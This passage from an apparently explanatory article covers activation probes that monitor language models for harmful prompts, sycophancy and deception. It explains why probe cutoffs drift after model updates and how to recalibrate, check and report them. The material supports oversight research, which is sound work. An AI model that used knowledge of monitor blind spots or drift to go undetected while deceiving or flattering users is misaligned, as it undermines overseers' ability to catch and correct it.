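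Nine of the ten increases occurred in the ten comparisons that started from a base model. Those ten comparisons also used a different prompt format from the other eight, so the results don't show which kind of update is riskier. The results also don't show how often cutoffs drift in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), whose findings Google used when it deployed probes against misuse, describes robustness to changes in the data as an unsolved problem. According to Shire and Kim, it evaluates probes at a single cutoff chosen on validation data.

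### Recalibrating the cutoff

The simplest fix is to keep the control texts, run them through the new model and set a new cutoff from their scores. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. They needed no new labels, because updating the model doesn't change whether a prompt is harmless.

For a trait probe, saved labels can be reused with a new model only if the readout token comes after the reply. A saved reply that was honest is still honest when a new model reads it. If the probe reads the colon before the reply, the correct label depends on what the model is about to write, and a new model may flatter where the old one did not. The researcher then has to sample new replies to the control prompts and have them judged.

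A new cutoff restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. In the Mistral example, the probe detected 39.6 percent of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1 percent after recalibration. Measuring the detection rate requires labelled examples of the trait. If the rate has fallen too far, the probe needs retraining.

Shire and Kim also tested a quick check that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the control scores. It puts their values from before and after the update into the bell-curve formula above and warns if the estimated false-positive rate has at least doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of layer, model and dataset, this caught 92 percent of the real changes of that size and gave no warning in 90 percent of the other cases. A check based on large falls in AUROC caught only 2 percent of the real changes.

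The controls for these checks also need to include hard cases, such as safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on those prompts was 2.18 times as high as before, compared with only 1.17 times as high on ordinary harmless prompts. A check that used only ordinary controls would have missed the larger increase.

Recalibrating probabilities takes more data than moving a cutoff. A common method, Platt scaling, fits new constants A and B in

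p = 1/(1 + e^(−(As + B)))

using labelled examples with and without the trait. These probabilities may not carry over either. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.023 within a domain but 0.156 across domains.

### Reporting the score without a cutoff

A cutoff is unnecessary if nobody has to act on individual replies. A researcher who wants to know whether one model is more sycophantic than another can compare their mean scores. In the earlier comparison, with d = 1.5 and a rise in sycophantic replies from 10 to 20 percent, the difference in means was about three standard errors. Counting replies above a cutoff with a 1 percent false-positive rate would have given a difference of 2.2 standard errors from the same 2,000 replies.

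Ranking tasks don't need a cutoff either. McKenzie and colleagues send a fixed share of conversations to a larger model, choosing those whose scores are closest to the median. They use the median rather than a probability of 0.5 because their probe's probabilities are not well calibrated.

A raw score should still be reported with a reference point. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) subtracts the median score on Alpaca from each deception score, so a typical ordinary reply scores zero. This corrects for a uniform shift but not for a change in spread, and Shire and Kim found that updates often change both. A percentile, such as "higher than 97 percent of trait-free replies at this token", corrects for both. It is easy to understand and can be recomputed for each model from the same control texts.
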